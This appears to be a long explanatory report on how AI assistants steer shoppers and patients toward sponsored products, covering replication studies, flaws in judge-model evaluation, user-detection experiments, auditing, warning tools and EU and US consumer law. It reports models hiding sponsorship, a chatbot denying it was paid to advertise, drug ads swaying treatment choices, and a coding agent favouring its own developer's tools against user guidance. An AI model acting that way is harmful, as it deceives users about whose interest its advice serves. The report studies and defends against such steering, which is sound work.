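Maier and colleagues repeated the tests on ten open-weight models, plus GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, running each model 100 times per experiment. The rate at which models recommended the sponsored flight ranged from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. It averaged 47% for the open-weight models and 53% for the two from OpenAI. All ten open-weight models recommended the flight more often to wealthier users, although the difference was statistically clear for only three. The two newest Qwen models, from February and April 2026, had the highest rates, so the behaviour isn't confined to old models.

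Their first attempt had produced very different numbers, because of three technical faults that gave no error message:

1. The model that judged the answers could write only 64 tokens, or word fragments. A judge that reasons first used them all up before reaching a verdict, and the software recorded every trial as "unclear". The sponsored flight's measured share was 4.7%, when the original results implied about 65%.
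2. Some models returned their answer in a field meant for reasoning. The software read only the usual field, stored an empty reply and never judged it, so surfacing looked rarer than it was.
3. The judge could read the model's private reasoning as well as its answer. The reasoning often quoted the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt, and the judge took this as disclosure to the user. The measured rate of hidden sponsorship was 3%, compared with about 96% in the original.

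All three faults made the models look better than they were. A company that tested its own assistant with the same faults could sincerely report that the assistant hardly ever favours sponsors.

Even when the software works, the results depend on which model judges the answers. Maier and colleagues had three models judge the same 1,000 answers to the flight test. GPT-4o found a sponsored recommendation in 47% of them, the open model gpt-oss-120b in 65%, and GPT-4o-mini in 71%. The disagreement was worse on hidden sponsorship, which GPT-4o found in 33% of all answers to the second test and gpt-oss-120b in 5%. Wu and colleagues' own rates for hidden sponsorship rest on GPT-4o's judgement alone, so they are much less certain than the rates for surfacing, on which the judges largely agreed.

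Some results also failed to replicate. GPT-3.5 Turbo brought up the sponsored flight in 73% to 86% of Wu and colleagues' original trials, but in 11% of Maier and colleagues'. GPT-4o did so in 79% of Maier and colleagues' trials, which is within the original range of 66% to 92%. The large difference for GPT-3.5 Turbo suggests that the two teams' software still differed somewhere, or that OpenAI had changed the model in the meantime.

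The reproduction's strongest-looking result is for loans, where Maier and colleagues counted both OpenAI models as promoting a payday lender in all 200 trials and the ten other models as doing so in 958 of 1,000. They counted any answer that contained certain words, including two lenders' names and the phrase "payday loan", so an answer that said "avoid payday loans", as a good adviser might, would also count. They read 30 random answers and concluded that such mistakes affected fewer than 2%, but the sample is too small to show this. Even if it contained no mistakes, the true rate could be as high as about 10%. Most of the answers probably did promote the lenders, as Wu and colleagues also found, but the method is not precise enough to establish that all 200 from the OpenAI models did.

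### Influence without an instruction

An operator may be able to favour a sponsor without instructing the model to do so. In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026, Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested whether an advertisement in the model's input is enough. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that they gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 clinical cases written by physicians. Each case came either alone or directly after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement, which described the drug but didn't ask the model to recommend it.

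In *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (Jeannot, 2026), which covers 258,559 answers, the models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the advertisement and 47.6% of the time with it. The effect varied widely by developer. The three Gemini models shifted by more than 20 percentage points and OpenAI's models by 3 to 18, while the three most advanced Claude models showed no clear effect. In four combinations of model and case, the rate of choosing the advertised drug rose from 0% to 100%.

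The advertisements persuaded the models. When models explained their choice in their own words, they repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's arguments if they had picked the advertised drug and 19.4% otherwise. Only 29.9% of the explanations mentioned the advertisement, so a patient would often see a medical argument without learning that it came from the manufacturer.

The advertisements shifted the models' choices among acceptable treatments but did not clearly increase recommendations of unproven supplements or plainly inferior drugs. The models' medical knowledge seems to have protected patients from bad options, but a doctor checking an answer would find nothing wrong with a biased choice between good ones. The headphone shopper is in the same position, since Models A and B are both reasonable.

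This can happen in a real assistant only if the model can read the advertisement. An ad that the software adds below a finished answer can't influence that answer. Omar and colleagues put the advertisement inside the question and asked only one question per conversation. They didn't test whether the altered recommendations changed what doctors prescribed or patients asked for.

Shopping agents are more exposed, because they read pages where advertisements are part of the results. *CAVEAT* (2026) reports a test of GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, in a purpose-built shop. Without sponsored listings, the agent bought the best product every time. When the shop placed the products it preferred in slots near the top, labelled "sponsored", the agent bought the best product 63.3% of the time. In a separate test, the agent never bought a certain inferior product in 60 attempts, but bought it in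 48 of 60 when it was in a sponsored slot. The shop gave the agent no instructions and no new argument for the product, so the change was almost entirely due to how the shop presented its listings. Here the influence came from the shop, which an agent's operator may not control.

A model can also favour its own developer without any sponsor. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* describes a test in which coding agents wrote programs that needed to call an AI model. Given a free choice, Anthropic's Claude used Anthropic's own software kit more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex used OpenAI's essentially every time. When the researchers told each agent that the rival's product was better, Codex mostly switched, but Claude kept choosing Anthropic's about as often as before. The cause may be innocent, since a developer has good reason to train its model on its own tools. But the customer still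 gets a program that depends on the developer's paid service, and there is no instruction in a system prompt that anyone could find and delete.

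## Why steering is hard to notice, and what helps

A shopper who asks for headphones and is recommended Model A can rarely tell whether a commission influenced the answer. Sometimes the answer doesn't reveal any steering, because the assistant might have recommended Model A anyway. But people also miss steering when the evidence is on the screen. These problems need different remedies. A warning can point out a slanted description, but it can't alert shoppers to a product that neither they nor the warning software has seen.

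### What a single answer reveals

*Illustration 4 (invented numbers).* An assistant puts Model A first in 62% of its answers when Model A pays the commission, and in 44% when Model B pays it. A shopper who considers the two arrangements equally likely then sees Model A in first place. The probability that Model A is paying rises from 50% to only

$$\frac{0.62}{0.62 + 0.44} \approx 58\%$$

Moving the commission changes nearly one answer in five, but this shopper has learned almost nothing, because the assistant often recommends Model A even when the commission is on Model B. To learn more, the shopper would have to see how the assistant answers the same request with the commission on Model B, and only the operator can produce that answer.

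Asking a friend to try the same request does little to reveal steering. Answers vary from one run to the next, and assistants adapt to what they know about each user, so two people can get different answers without any steering. Identical answers can also mislead. The two shoppers in Li's example had the same conversation, but it suited only one of them.

A second source seems to help slightly, because people can compare the two and a contradiction raises some doubts. In Wang and colleagues' experiment on review summaries, participants said they had all the information they needed in 89.3% of cases when the AI summary agreed with the customer reviews, and in 80.6% when the two conflicted.

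Participants could also name some of what was missing. Those who had read positive reviews asked for negative ones, and some wanted to see how the star ratings were distributed. They could ask because they knew shops have this information. A shopper who has never heard of Model B can't ask about it, so omission is probably the hardest kind of steering to notice, although none of the experiments described so far tests this directly.

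### Missing what is on the screen

People may fail to notice steering because a steered answer can contain no false statement. If this were the main reason, they should catch steering that does involve falsehoods. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with an assistant based on GPT-4o. At ten set points, the assistant had instructions to use a *dark pattern*, a technique for steering people against their interests. Participants could flag any message they thought contained one, but 80% flagged none of the ten.

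In some of these messages, the assistant falsely claimed human experiences, such as remembering the smell of bread. Participants flagged these claims only 14% of the time, which was still the highest rate for any of the five patterns. They flagged flattery 4% of the time. People missed most of the false claims, though avoiding false statements may make steering even harder to notice.

The trip also included a choice between two real hotels. The assistant called one "a boutique gem" and described it warmly in two or three sentences, but gave the other a single plain sentence, so it combined persuasion with uneven detail. The favoured hotel cost more and had a lower Google rating, which participants could check by following a link.

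The dark patterns were visible to someone looking for them. Two researchers separately read a random sample of the assistant's messages without knowing which the script had targeted. Each found a dark pattern in 45 of the 51 targeted messages and in only 2 of the other 99. Ordinary users may have missed the patterns because they were busy planning a trip. Or they may have had doubts without bothering to press the flag button, so the flags may undercount what users noticed.

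Steering may also be hard to notice because it looks like the service people asked for. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested this with chatbots based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Some of the 179 participants used an ordinary chatbot. For the others, the software picked a product related to the topic and had the model work it into the answer, with or without a "Sponsored" link on the page. The study therefore combines product selection with persuasion, and it measured what people noticed and thought, but not what they bought.

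Between 67% and 88% of participants in the groups with ads noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant assumed that the chatbot recommended Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook the promotional links for references. When the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, participants rated the version with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than the version without ads.

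The ads were easier to spot when they were out of place. One participant complained that the chatbot had put an ad for Canva, a design service, in their cover letter. In a shopping conversation, users expect product recommendations, so they don't have this clue. Tang and colleagues also put an ad in every answer where it was remotely relevant, and occasional ads might attract even less attention.

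### Ordinary search has the same problem

The book experiment by Salvi and colleagues suggests that steering is about as hard to notice on a search page as in a chat, even though an assistant mixes advice and promotion in a way that a page of search results doesn't. Detection accuracy was 2.9% when the sponsored books simply came first on an ordinary search page and 3.6% when they came first in the chat, a difference that could easily be chance.

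The 2.9% is the share of people who reported bias (11.7%) multiplied by the share of the books they named that were sponsored (24.4%). If the same people had named books at random, about 20% of their answers would have been right, and the score would have been 2.3%. People who searched in the ordinary way therefore did hardly better than if they had guessed.

Detection rose to 17.9% when the model openly praised the sponsored books. Readers can become suspicious of persuasive sentences, but a changed order gives them very little to notice in either format. The comparison is limited because placement hardly affected which books people chose, so participants had little influence to notice. The assistant stood out in this experiment because it could change many more choices without most people noticing.

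### Noticing, identifying and resisting

A user who notices that an assistant is biased may not know which product it favours, and a user who knows may still buy it. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment that measured all of this. In it, 528 people in the United Kingdom talked to a shopping assistant based on GPT-4 for up to ten minutes and then said which of two Haruki Murakami novels they would buy.

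The assistant had instructions to steer each person subtly toward one of the two novels, chosen at random, by stressing its strengths and playing down its weaknesses, but without lying. This is persuasion, because the assistant argued for one book while both were always available. It mentioned the favoured book about 15 times per conversation and the other about 9 times.

The share of people choosing each book was about 36 percentage points higher when the assistant promoted it than when the assistant promoted the other book. Werner and colleagues conclude that about 36% of participants would have switched if the assistant had favoured the other book, which assumes that nobody reacted by choosing the opposite of what it promoted. The study had no group with a neutral assistant, but the 36 points are the sum of the effects of steering toward each book, so the average effect compared with neutral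 advice was about 18 points.

After choosing, participants said whether the assistant had tried to influence them and, if so, toward which book. They earned a bonus if both answers were right. About 39% did not notice the steering. Of those who did, 96.3% named the right book. Since a guess would be right half the time, the 3.7% error rate suggests that only about 7% of them guessed.

Participants who noticed the steering were still more likely to choose a book when the assistant promoted it than when it promoted the other one. The effect was somewhat larger among those who hadn't noticed, though the evidence for this difference is weak. Some people may have recognized the bias only when the researchers asked about it, after they had chosen.

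People noticed steering far more often in the experiment by Werner and colleagues than in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, where 22.3% reported bias under plain persuasion. Werner and colleagues had told everyone that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. They also paid for correct answers, offered only two books and used an older model. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so neither study gives a general rate at which people notice steering.

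Following advice that one knows to be biased isn't always a mistake. A participant who realised that the assistant was promoting *Kafka on the Shore* still didn't know which novel they would enjoy more, and most of what they knew about both came from the assistant. They could discount its enthusiasm, but they had no independent description of the novels to use instead.

### Feeling influenced

Noticing that they have changed their minds seems an unreliable way for users to detect steering, since participants in Wang and colleagues' study tended to underestimate how much the AI summaries had changed their views. They overestimated a summary's effect in only about 5% of cases.

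Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) found in *Annie, Are You Okay?* that people were better at sensing influence when an AI argued openly. They asked 240 American investors to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. The investors then discussed the choice with GPT-5.4, which argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. Afterwards, the investors ranked the companies again. The screen showed the AI's ranking beside the investor's own.

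For half the participants, the AI connected its arguments to personal facts such as their job, income or household. The companies, evidence and order of the arguments stayed the same. With this tailoring, 59.2% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without it. Tailoring also moved people's rankings closer to the AI's by an extra 0.5 points, on a scale where swapping two neighbouring companies counts as 2. That is roughly one more swap for every four people.

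Participants who received tailored arguments reported feeling more influenced, so they were partly aware of the effect. But their ratings of the AI's correctness, trustworthiness, intelligence and likeability did not detectably change. People who disagreed most with the AI at the start moved furthest toward its view, because they had the most room to move, but they rated its advice as less correct. The experiment measures persuasion and doesn't show that anyone chose badly, since any ranking of the three companies was defensible.

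An adviser can also seem convincing without changing what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maximilian Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a donation with a chatbot or another person, or decide without advice. Participants found the chatbots more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers, but their donations did not differ between the groups.

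These results also mean that an operator can't rule out steering just because customers report high satisfaction in surveys and make few complaints. If Rahman and colleagues had asked only whether people trusted the AI and found it helpful, they would have missed the difference that tailoring made to the rankings.

### What an auditor needs

An auditor with access to the operator's systems can make the comparison that the shopper in Illustration 4 couldn't. Salvi and colleagues note that auditing is difficult without access to a system's objectives, constraints and logs. Each of these helps auditors detect a different form of steering.

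The system prompt shows written instructions, such as an order to make sponsored products sound attractive, but not a sorting rule elsewhere in the software or a preference the model learned in training.

To find omissions, an auditor needs the full candidate list at every stage, because the final answer doesn't show why Model B is missing. If the search returned Model B but the model never received it, a rule in between removed it. If the search never returned Model B, the auditor should look at which shops and catalogues the software consults.

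**Logs** record what real users received, including the questions the assistant asked and what it put in the basket. Without them, an operator could give the auditor a version of the assistant that doesn't steer, while customers use one that does. Because logs contain private conversations, the auditor needs a secure way to examine them.

The strongest evidence of cause comes from **repeated runs with the sponsorship swapped**. The auditor sends the same requests with Model A sponsored and then with Model B sponsored, and calculates

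$$\Delta = P(\text{A first} \mid \text{A sponsored}) - P(\text{A first} \mid \text{B sponsored})$$

In Illustration 4, Δ is 62% − 44%, or 18 points. With 400 runs of each kind, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the auditor could be confident that sponsorship matters. With only 20 runs of each kind, the margin is about 30 points, and the same result could easily be due to chance.

Swapping also deals with a problem Tang and colleagues raise. Their participants couldn't tell whether a brand appeared because someone had paid for it or because the assistant had learned about it in training. If the assistant favours Model A because of its training, it will do so in both sets of runs, and the subtraction will largely cancel out that preference.

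Andreas Maier and colleagues, who repeated the tests with the Mumbai flights, kept records that others can check. They randomised the sponsoring airlines, ran each model 100 times per test and saved every reply beside the verdicts of three judging models, so anyone who doubts a verdict can judge the reply again. Such checks matter because hidden faults in their first attempt had made the models look much less biased than they were.

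These runs measure what the assistant recommends, which is enough to detect a biased order or an omission. To learn whether the assistant's wording changes what people choose, the auditor has to test it on people. Werner and colleagues in effect did a swapped run with human participants, having the assistant promote one novel to half of them and the other to the rest.

### Why labels help so little

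A label can fail because people don't see it. About half the participants in Tang and colleagues' labelled groups did not notice the "Sponsored" link, and only three or four clicked it. The researchers modelled it on Google's labels for sponsored search results, so the design wasn't unusually obscure.

People may also see a sponsorship label without concluding that the sponsorship affects the advice. In the labelled version of Salvi and colleagues' experiment, about 60% of participants said they had noticed no bias, although the researchers had warned them that the chatbot would promote some products. The researchers suggest that participants may not have thought of sponsorship as bias. After the debriefing, people in this group gave up their books about as often as people who had seen no label, so they seem to have learned something from the debriefing that they had not learned from the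 label.

Even users who understand the label may have no better information to rely on. A label on Model A gives the shopper a reason for doubt, but no information about how much noise Model B blocks. This lack of information could be why investors in Greubel and colleagues' study followed a bank's chatbot about as often as a neutral one.

Labels do have some effect. Tang and colleagues' participants trusted the chatbot less when it disclosed its advertising. That gives operators a reason to keep labels inconspicuous, since a prominent one may reduce users' trust whether or not it helps them choose.

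Instead of using the link, about 18 participants asked the chatbot about its advertising or told it to stop, and one accused it of being a "spokesbot". GPT-4o usually prioritized these requests, while GPT-3.5 struggled to remove the ads. Tang and colleagues recommend building advertising controls into the chat, so users can ask why they are seeing a product and which parts of an answer a sponsor has influenced. But the operator's instructions can limit how honest those answers are, and one participant complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise.

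### Asking for a neutral comparison

Users can also change the request. In the flight test, models had to choose between a cheap flight and a much more expensive sponsored one. Andreas Maier and colleagues added one of four short sentences to the user's message, and the table shows how often the models then recommended the sponsored flight.

| Request added by the user | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
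|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The last request nearly eliminated the bias. Across 1,000 paired trials with the open-weight models, it removed a sponsored recommendation in 465 cases, and in 6 it introduced one. The choice of judging model made little difference. Asking the assistant to act as an independent adviser was much less reliable, and two of the models still recommended the sponsored flight in over 40% of trials.

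It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the table. The request also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, which worked almost as well alone. Nobody tested a request for a table without a rule for choosing. The safest reading is that a clear criterion protects users well when one option is obviously better by that criterion, and that a table may add a little.

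The headphone shopper has no such simple criterion, because both models fit the budget and the better choice depends on what the shopper values. A closer equivalent would be to ask for every suitable pair under $150, with battery life in hours and noise reduction in decibels, ranked by noise reduction. The list would show Model B's advantage, but to ask for it, the shopper has to know that noise reduction matters and that headphones differ in it.

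A table can contain only information the model has received. In the flight test, the researchers had put both flights in the prompt, so the model could always list the cheap one. If an operator removes Model B from the catalogue, even a neutral table will compare Model A with worse products. A table also can't include a laboratory's measurements if the search software excluded them. And if the assistant chooses the columns, it may leave out the one that favours the rival.

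The operator's instruction in the flight test was also fairly mild. An operator that wanted to defeat requests for comparisons could tell the model to refuse them or to put the sponsored product at the top of every table. The experiment doesn't show how the models would respond to such instructions, and it involved no human users. Maier and colleagues see teaching people to ask for comparisons as a powerful remedy that requires few resources, but it protects only those who remember to ask.

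They also point out that their best user request worked better than an operator's instruction to serve only the customer, which lowered GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%. This doesn't mean users have more control than operators, because an operator that wanted unbiased recommendations could delete the line about sponsors.

### Warnings during the conversation

People who don't think to ask for a comparison might benefit from software that watches the conversation for them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built such a tool, which appears as a cartoon dog beside the chat. A separate model checks each message for the five dark patterns, and the dog barks when the model finds one. Participants in the experiment received either no help or one of four versions of the tool. Two versions explained the patterns before the conversation, and two gave warnings during it. One of each kind also required participants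 to write something.

The only version that clearly worked warned people during the conversation and let them dismiss the warning. It lowered the share of steered suggestions that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. When people had to write a reply to each warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not reliably different from having no tool. Explaining the patterns in advance had no clear effect either. With only about 30 people in each group, the study was too small to rule out modest benefits from the other versions.

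The successful warnings did not make participants flag more messages or report greater awareness of manipulation. People may be able to resist steering without being able to point to it, or they may have seen no reason to flag a message when a warning had already done so. The result is nearly the opposite of Salvi and colleagues' finding that labels improved detection without reliably changing choices.

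This tool could catch some of the uneven descriptions in the headphone example, because its instructions for spotting favouritism include looking for several sentences about one option and only one about the other. But it is given only the conversation, so it can't detect that the operator removed Model B before the assistant wrote anything.

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026) report a larger effect. They had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a hidden harmful aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money toward high-risk decisions. After the third reply, half the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the interface tagged manipulative replies for them, and they could open a tag to see the suspicious phrase, the tactic and the hidden aim. These participants moved 78% less toward the belief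 the chatbot was promoting than those without this help.

That figure is close to a best case, because the warnings displayed the chatbot's own plans: the tactic and aim it recorded before each reply. An operator that wanted to manipulate users would be unlikely to reveal such plans. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two of the researchers agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier barely agreed with either of them, scoring between 0.01 and 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

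The researchers who checked the Watchdog conversations agreed much more closely, at 0.78 on the same scale. The dark patterns in those conversations were cruder and followed set instructions, which probably made them easier to recognise. A warning tool may therefore catch clumsy steering more reliably than the subtle kind that users most need help with.

The experiment also doesn't show how much the detailed explanations added, because everyone who received them also saw the general notice, which alone may have made them suspicious. Both warning studies mainly concern persuasion and other influence through what an assistant writes, so their results may not carry over to a biased ranking or a prepared basket.

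### Showing the ranking and keeping sales out of it

An operator can make an assistant easier to check by showing how it ranked the products. *Cleo* (Schott, Lattenkamp and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with an assistant for buying laptops. A language model turns the user's request into requirements, such as a budget of £1,000 and a terabyte of storage. A separate program then ranks 3,638 laptops by fixed rules. It removes those with the wrong brand or type of graphics processor, adds up how far each remaining laptop falls short on price, memory, storage and screen size, and puts the lowest total first.

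A button labelled "Why this ranking?" opens a table of these shortfalls. In the published example, one laptop costs £1,291 and meets every requirement except price, while another costs £887 but has only half the requested storage. The program ranks the more expensive one higher because it has the lower score, 0.58 against 0.97. The language model's written comparison, which seems to concern the same two laptops, recommends the cheaper one as the best fit.

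This design lets users see that the ranking and the advice conflict, which an ordinary chatbot wouldn't show them. But a fixed ranking doesn't guarantee that the advice will follow it, so an operator could publish an accurate score table and still have the model persuade people to choose something else.

A price of £1,291 is 29% over the budget, which by the legend should count as 0.29, but the table shows twice that. The storage shortfall also seems to count double, so the program apparently applies a weight that is missing from the legend. There is no sign of a commercial motive, but an undisclosed weight on battery life could favour Model A. Users can judge a ranking properly only if the assistant shows the weights. Ideally, it would also let them change the weights and see how the ranking changes.

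Schott and colleagues have not yet tested whether the explanations help people choose, and they acknowledge that the explanations may take effort to read. A ranking view also covers only the products in the catalogue. If Model B is missing from the catalogue, the scores will correctly show Model A as the best of the remaining products.

A more basic remedy is to separate recommendations from sales, so that the people and software choosing products have no information about commissions. The separation has to start with the questions, because in Li's experiment one-sided questions misled a recommender that had no information about the sponsorship. Advertisements also have to stay out of the text the model reads, since the medical models Omar and colleagues tested chose drugs more often when their input included advertisements for them.

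Those findings come from models and simulated shoppers. None of the studies described here compares what real customers buy from assistants with and without such a separation. An operator could at least check its own separation by swapping the commissions between products and running the assistant again. If the recommendations follow the commission, information about sales is still getting through.

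However, a result of zero would not be conclusive. Suppose the operator tests many versions of its assistant while Model A pays the higher commission, and keeps the one that earns the most. That version may favour battery life in its questions and descriptions without containing any information about commissions. Moving the commission afterwards would change nothing, because the bias is already built in. To find it, an auditor would need records of which versions the operator tested and why it chose that one.

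## What the law and company rules forbid

Few rules in EU or US federal law were written with AI assistants in mind, so regulators mostly have to apply general rules on manipulation, advertising and fair trading. How those rules apply to the headphone case depends on what the operator did. It might rank Model A first because of the commission without disclosing this, leave Model B off the list, or put Model A in the basket for the shopper to approve. In all three cases, the operator silently arranges the options instead of trying to persuade the shopper. The table shows the likely legal result of each for an ordinary adult spending $150.

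| Rule | Undisclosed paid ranking | Leaving out Model B | Preselecting Model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Probably allowed, because the harm is too small | Probably allowed, for the same reason | Probably allowed |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Banned if the commission buys the higher place | Banned only if it misleads shoppers about something important to their decision | Usually allowed if the shopper approves the purchase |
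| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Rarely applies to chatbots | Rarely applies | Rarely applies |
| EU Digital Fairness Act (proposal) | Banned, as now | Unclear | Allowed if the agent discloses the commission and the shopper confirms |
| US FTC Act, Section 5 | Deceptive if the ranking seems impartial | Deceptive if the list seems complete or impartial, and possibly unfair | Usually allowed with clear consent |

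### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. An operator breaks this rule only if it uses a forbidden technique, the technique impairs someone's decision, and significant harm results or is reasonably likely. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the article, but the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes that they are not binding.

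The forbidden techniques are subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The Commission considers a technique manipulative if it is designed to influence behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy, or if it objectively aims to do so. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information. A list headed "Best for you" that the operator has sorted by commission could count as deceptive, and removing Model B to raise sales of Model A could count as manipulative. The ban is least likely to cover a basket that openly shows Model A. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, so an operator couldn't avoid it by showing that automated testing had chosen the layout. But the ban applies only if the *AI system* deploys the technique. If an ordinary database filter removes Model B before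 the model receives the list, the operator could argue that its AI system didn't deploy the technique.

The technique must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, causing them to make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have made. Omission fits this condition well for shoppers who would otherwise have bought Model B, but a regulator would have to estimate how many such shoppers there were.

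Significant harm is the hardest condition to meet. The harm can be financial, and the Commission considers its severity, scale and duration, whether people can reverse it, and how vulnerable they are. A shopper who buys Model A instead of Model B hears somewhat more noise on the train. In the EU, they can normally also return headphones bought online within 14 days, though they would only do so if something made them want to.

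A regulator could argue that the losses should be added together, because the article also covers harm to a group. If a million shoppers each lost the equivalent of €10, the total would be €10 million, though nobody would have lost much. The wording leaves unclear whether that is significant harm. The article fits better when an assistant steers people in debt toward payday loans or savers toward an expensive pension, because a single decision can then cost someone a great deal.

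Under Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, common and legitimate commercial practices, for example in advertising, shouldn't *in themselves* count as harmful manipulation if they comply with the applicable law. This doesn't exempt advertising from Article 5. An operator that hides paid rankings in breach of consumer law can't rely on the recital, and even a lawful type of advertising could break Article 5 if a particular use of it met all three conditions. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Commission expects the ban to help prevent harmful AI-driven advertisements, which it couldn't do if advertising were exempt.

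### Paid ranking in EU consumer law

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is the more useful law for the headphone case, because it doesn't require significant harm. It covers any trader that targets consumers in the EU, wherever the trader is based. An annex lists practices that are always unfair. Since 2022, these have included providing search results without clearly disclosing advertisements or payments made specifically for a higher ranking. A regulator that finds an undisclosed payment of this kind doesn't have to show that anyone was misled.

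The ban refers to a consumer's "online search query". A shopper who asks an assistant for headphones under $150 and gets a list of products seems to have made one, although an operator might argue that a chat isn't a search. The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence of products, whatever technology the trader uses to present them, so the definition should cover a spoken answer or a paragraph of text as well as a page of links.

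Whether a commission counts as a payment for ranking depends on the deal. The 2019 directive that introduced the ban explains that payment can be indirect, such as a higher commission per sale that specifically leads to a higher place. If Model A's maker agreed to pay 12% instead of 5% to come first, the operator must disclose it. If the maker pays 12% to every website that sells its headphones and the operator chose on its own to sort by earnings, the maker can say that it never paid for a place. A shop that puts its own brand first receives no outside payment, so the ban is unlikely to apply.

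A separate duty covers part of that gap. A service that lets consumers search for products from different traders must explain the main factors that determine the ranking, including commission if it is one of them, and their relative importance. However, the explanation can be in a separate section of the site, where few shoppers will read it, and the duty doesn't apply to online search engines.

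**Leaving out Model B** is harder to challenge. The directive prohibits omitting material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, if the omission is likely to change that decision. A shop has no general duty to tell customers about rival products, but the omission is harder to justify when an assistant has offered to find "the best headphones for your commute." Even then, the regulator would have to show that Model B's existence was material and that the operator had no ordinary reason, such as low stock, to leave it out.

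The directive also prohibits presenting accurate information in a way that deceives the average consumer. This could apply to one-sided caveats about Model B, which are selective as well as persuasive.

The EU's specific rules on preselection mostly concern extras. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, a trader can't use a pre-ticked box to charge for something beyond the main purchase, such as a warranty. Model A is the main purchase, so this rule doesn't cover it. If the shopper sees the product and the price and then presses a button to pay, the operator has probably obtained valid consent, even though it chose the product for its commission.

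### Why the Digital Services Act misses most chatbots

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or distort their ability to make free and informed decisions. That describes all three acts well, but the article applies only to *online platforms*, such as marketplaces and social networks, which store information from their users and spread it to the public. A chatbot that writes a private answer for one person normally isn't an online platform. Article 25 still wouldn't apply if the chatbot were classified as a search engine, because the Act treats search engines as a separate category.

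An assistant inside a marketplace, such as Amazon's Rufus, has a closer connection to a platform. But Article 25 excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers. Hiding that a ranking is paid in order to sell headphones is one such practice, so the regulator would have to use the directive instead.

### The Digital Fairness Act, a proposal

The European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* on 11 November 2026. The Act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would keep the existing rules on misleading omissions and the list of banned practices, so undisclosed paid ranking would stay illegal.

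A new Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) finds that its wording is similar to Article 25's but its scope is much wider, since it would cover every trader with an online interface. That would include the operator of a chatbot. It is uncertain whether an incomplete list counts as a deceptive *interface* when the screen itself is clear and honest. The proposal also lists ten specific dark patterns. According to Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, one is making the highlighted option seem like the consumer's only choice. A basket that holds Model A and offers no visible way to change it might qualify.

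Article 26 covers software that can conclude contracts for a consumer. On first use, the consumer would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some purchases, or none. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), written by lawyers at William Fry, calls paragraph 4(b) the sharpest clause. If the agent's provider receives any payment for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation, whatever setting the consumer chose. An agent funded by subscriptions could therefore buy headphones without confirmation, but one that earns commission on a particular model would have to ask before buying it.

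This would change the preselected purchase more than the other two acts. The shopper would learn of the commission before paying, but the published account of the clause mentions no duty to show Model B. An assistant that only recommends products and links to shops can't conclude contracts, so Article 26 wouldn't apply to it. The article also excludes financial services, where steering could cost people the most.

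Experts disagree about how much the proposal would achieve. Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, thinks it closes gaps left by the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, including shopping agents (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026, *Digitalregeln*). Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, writes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that it still leaves too much work to users. Article 26 partly supports that criticism, because it relies on a disclosure and a confirmation, and labels changed people's choices little in the experiments described earlier. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal protects people well enough when AI agents are involved.

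None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must first agree on a text. The rules would then apply 12 months after entering into force and, according to the Science Media Center, by 2030 at the latest. In some cross-border cases, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

### Deception and unfairness in the United States

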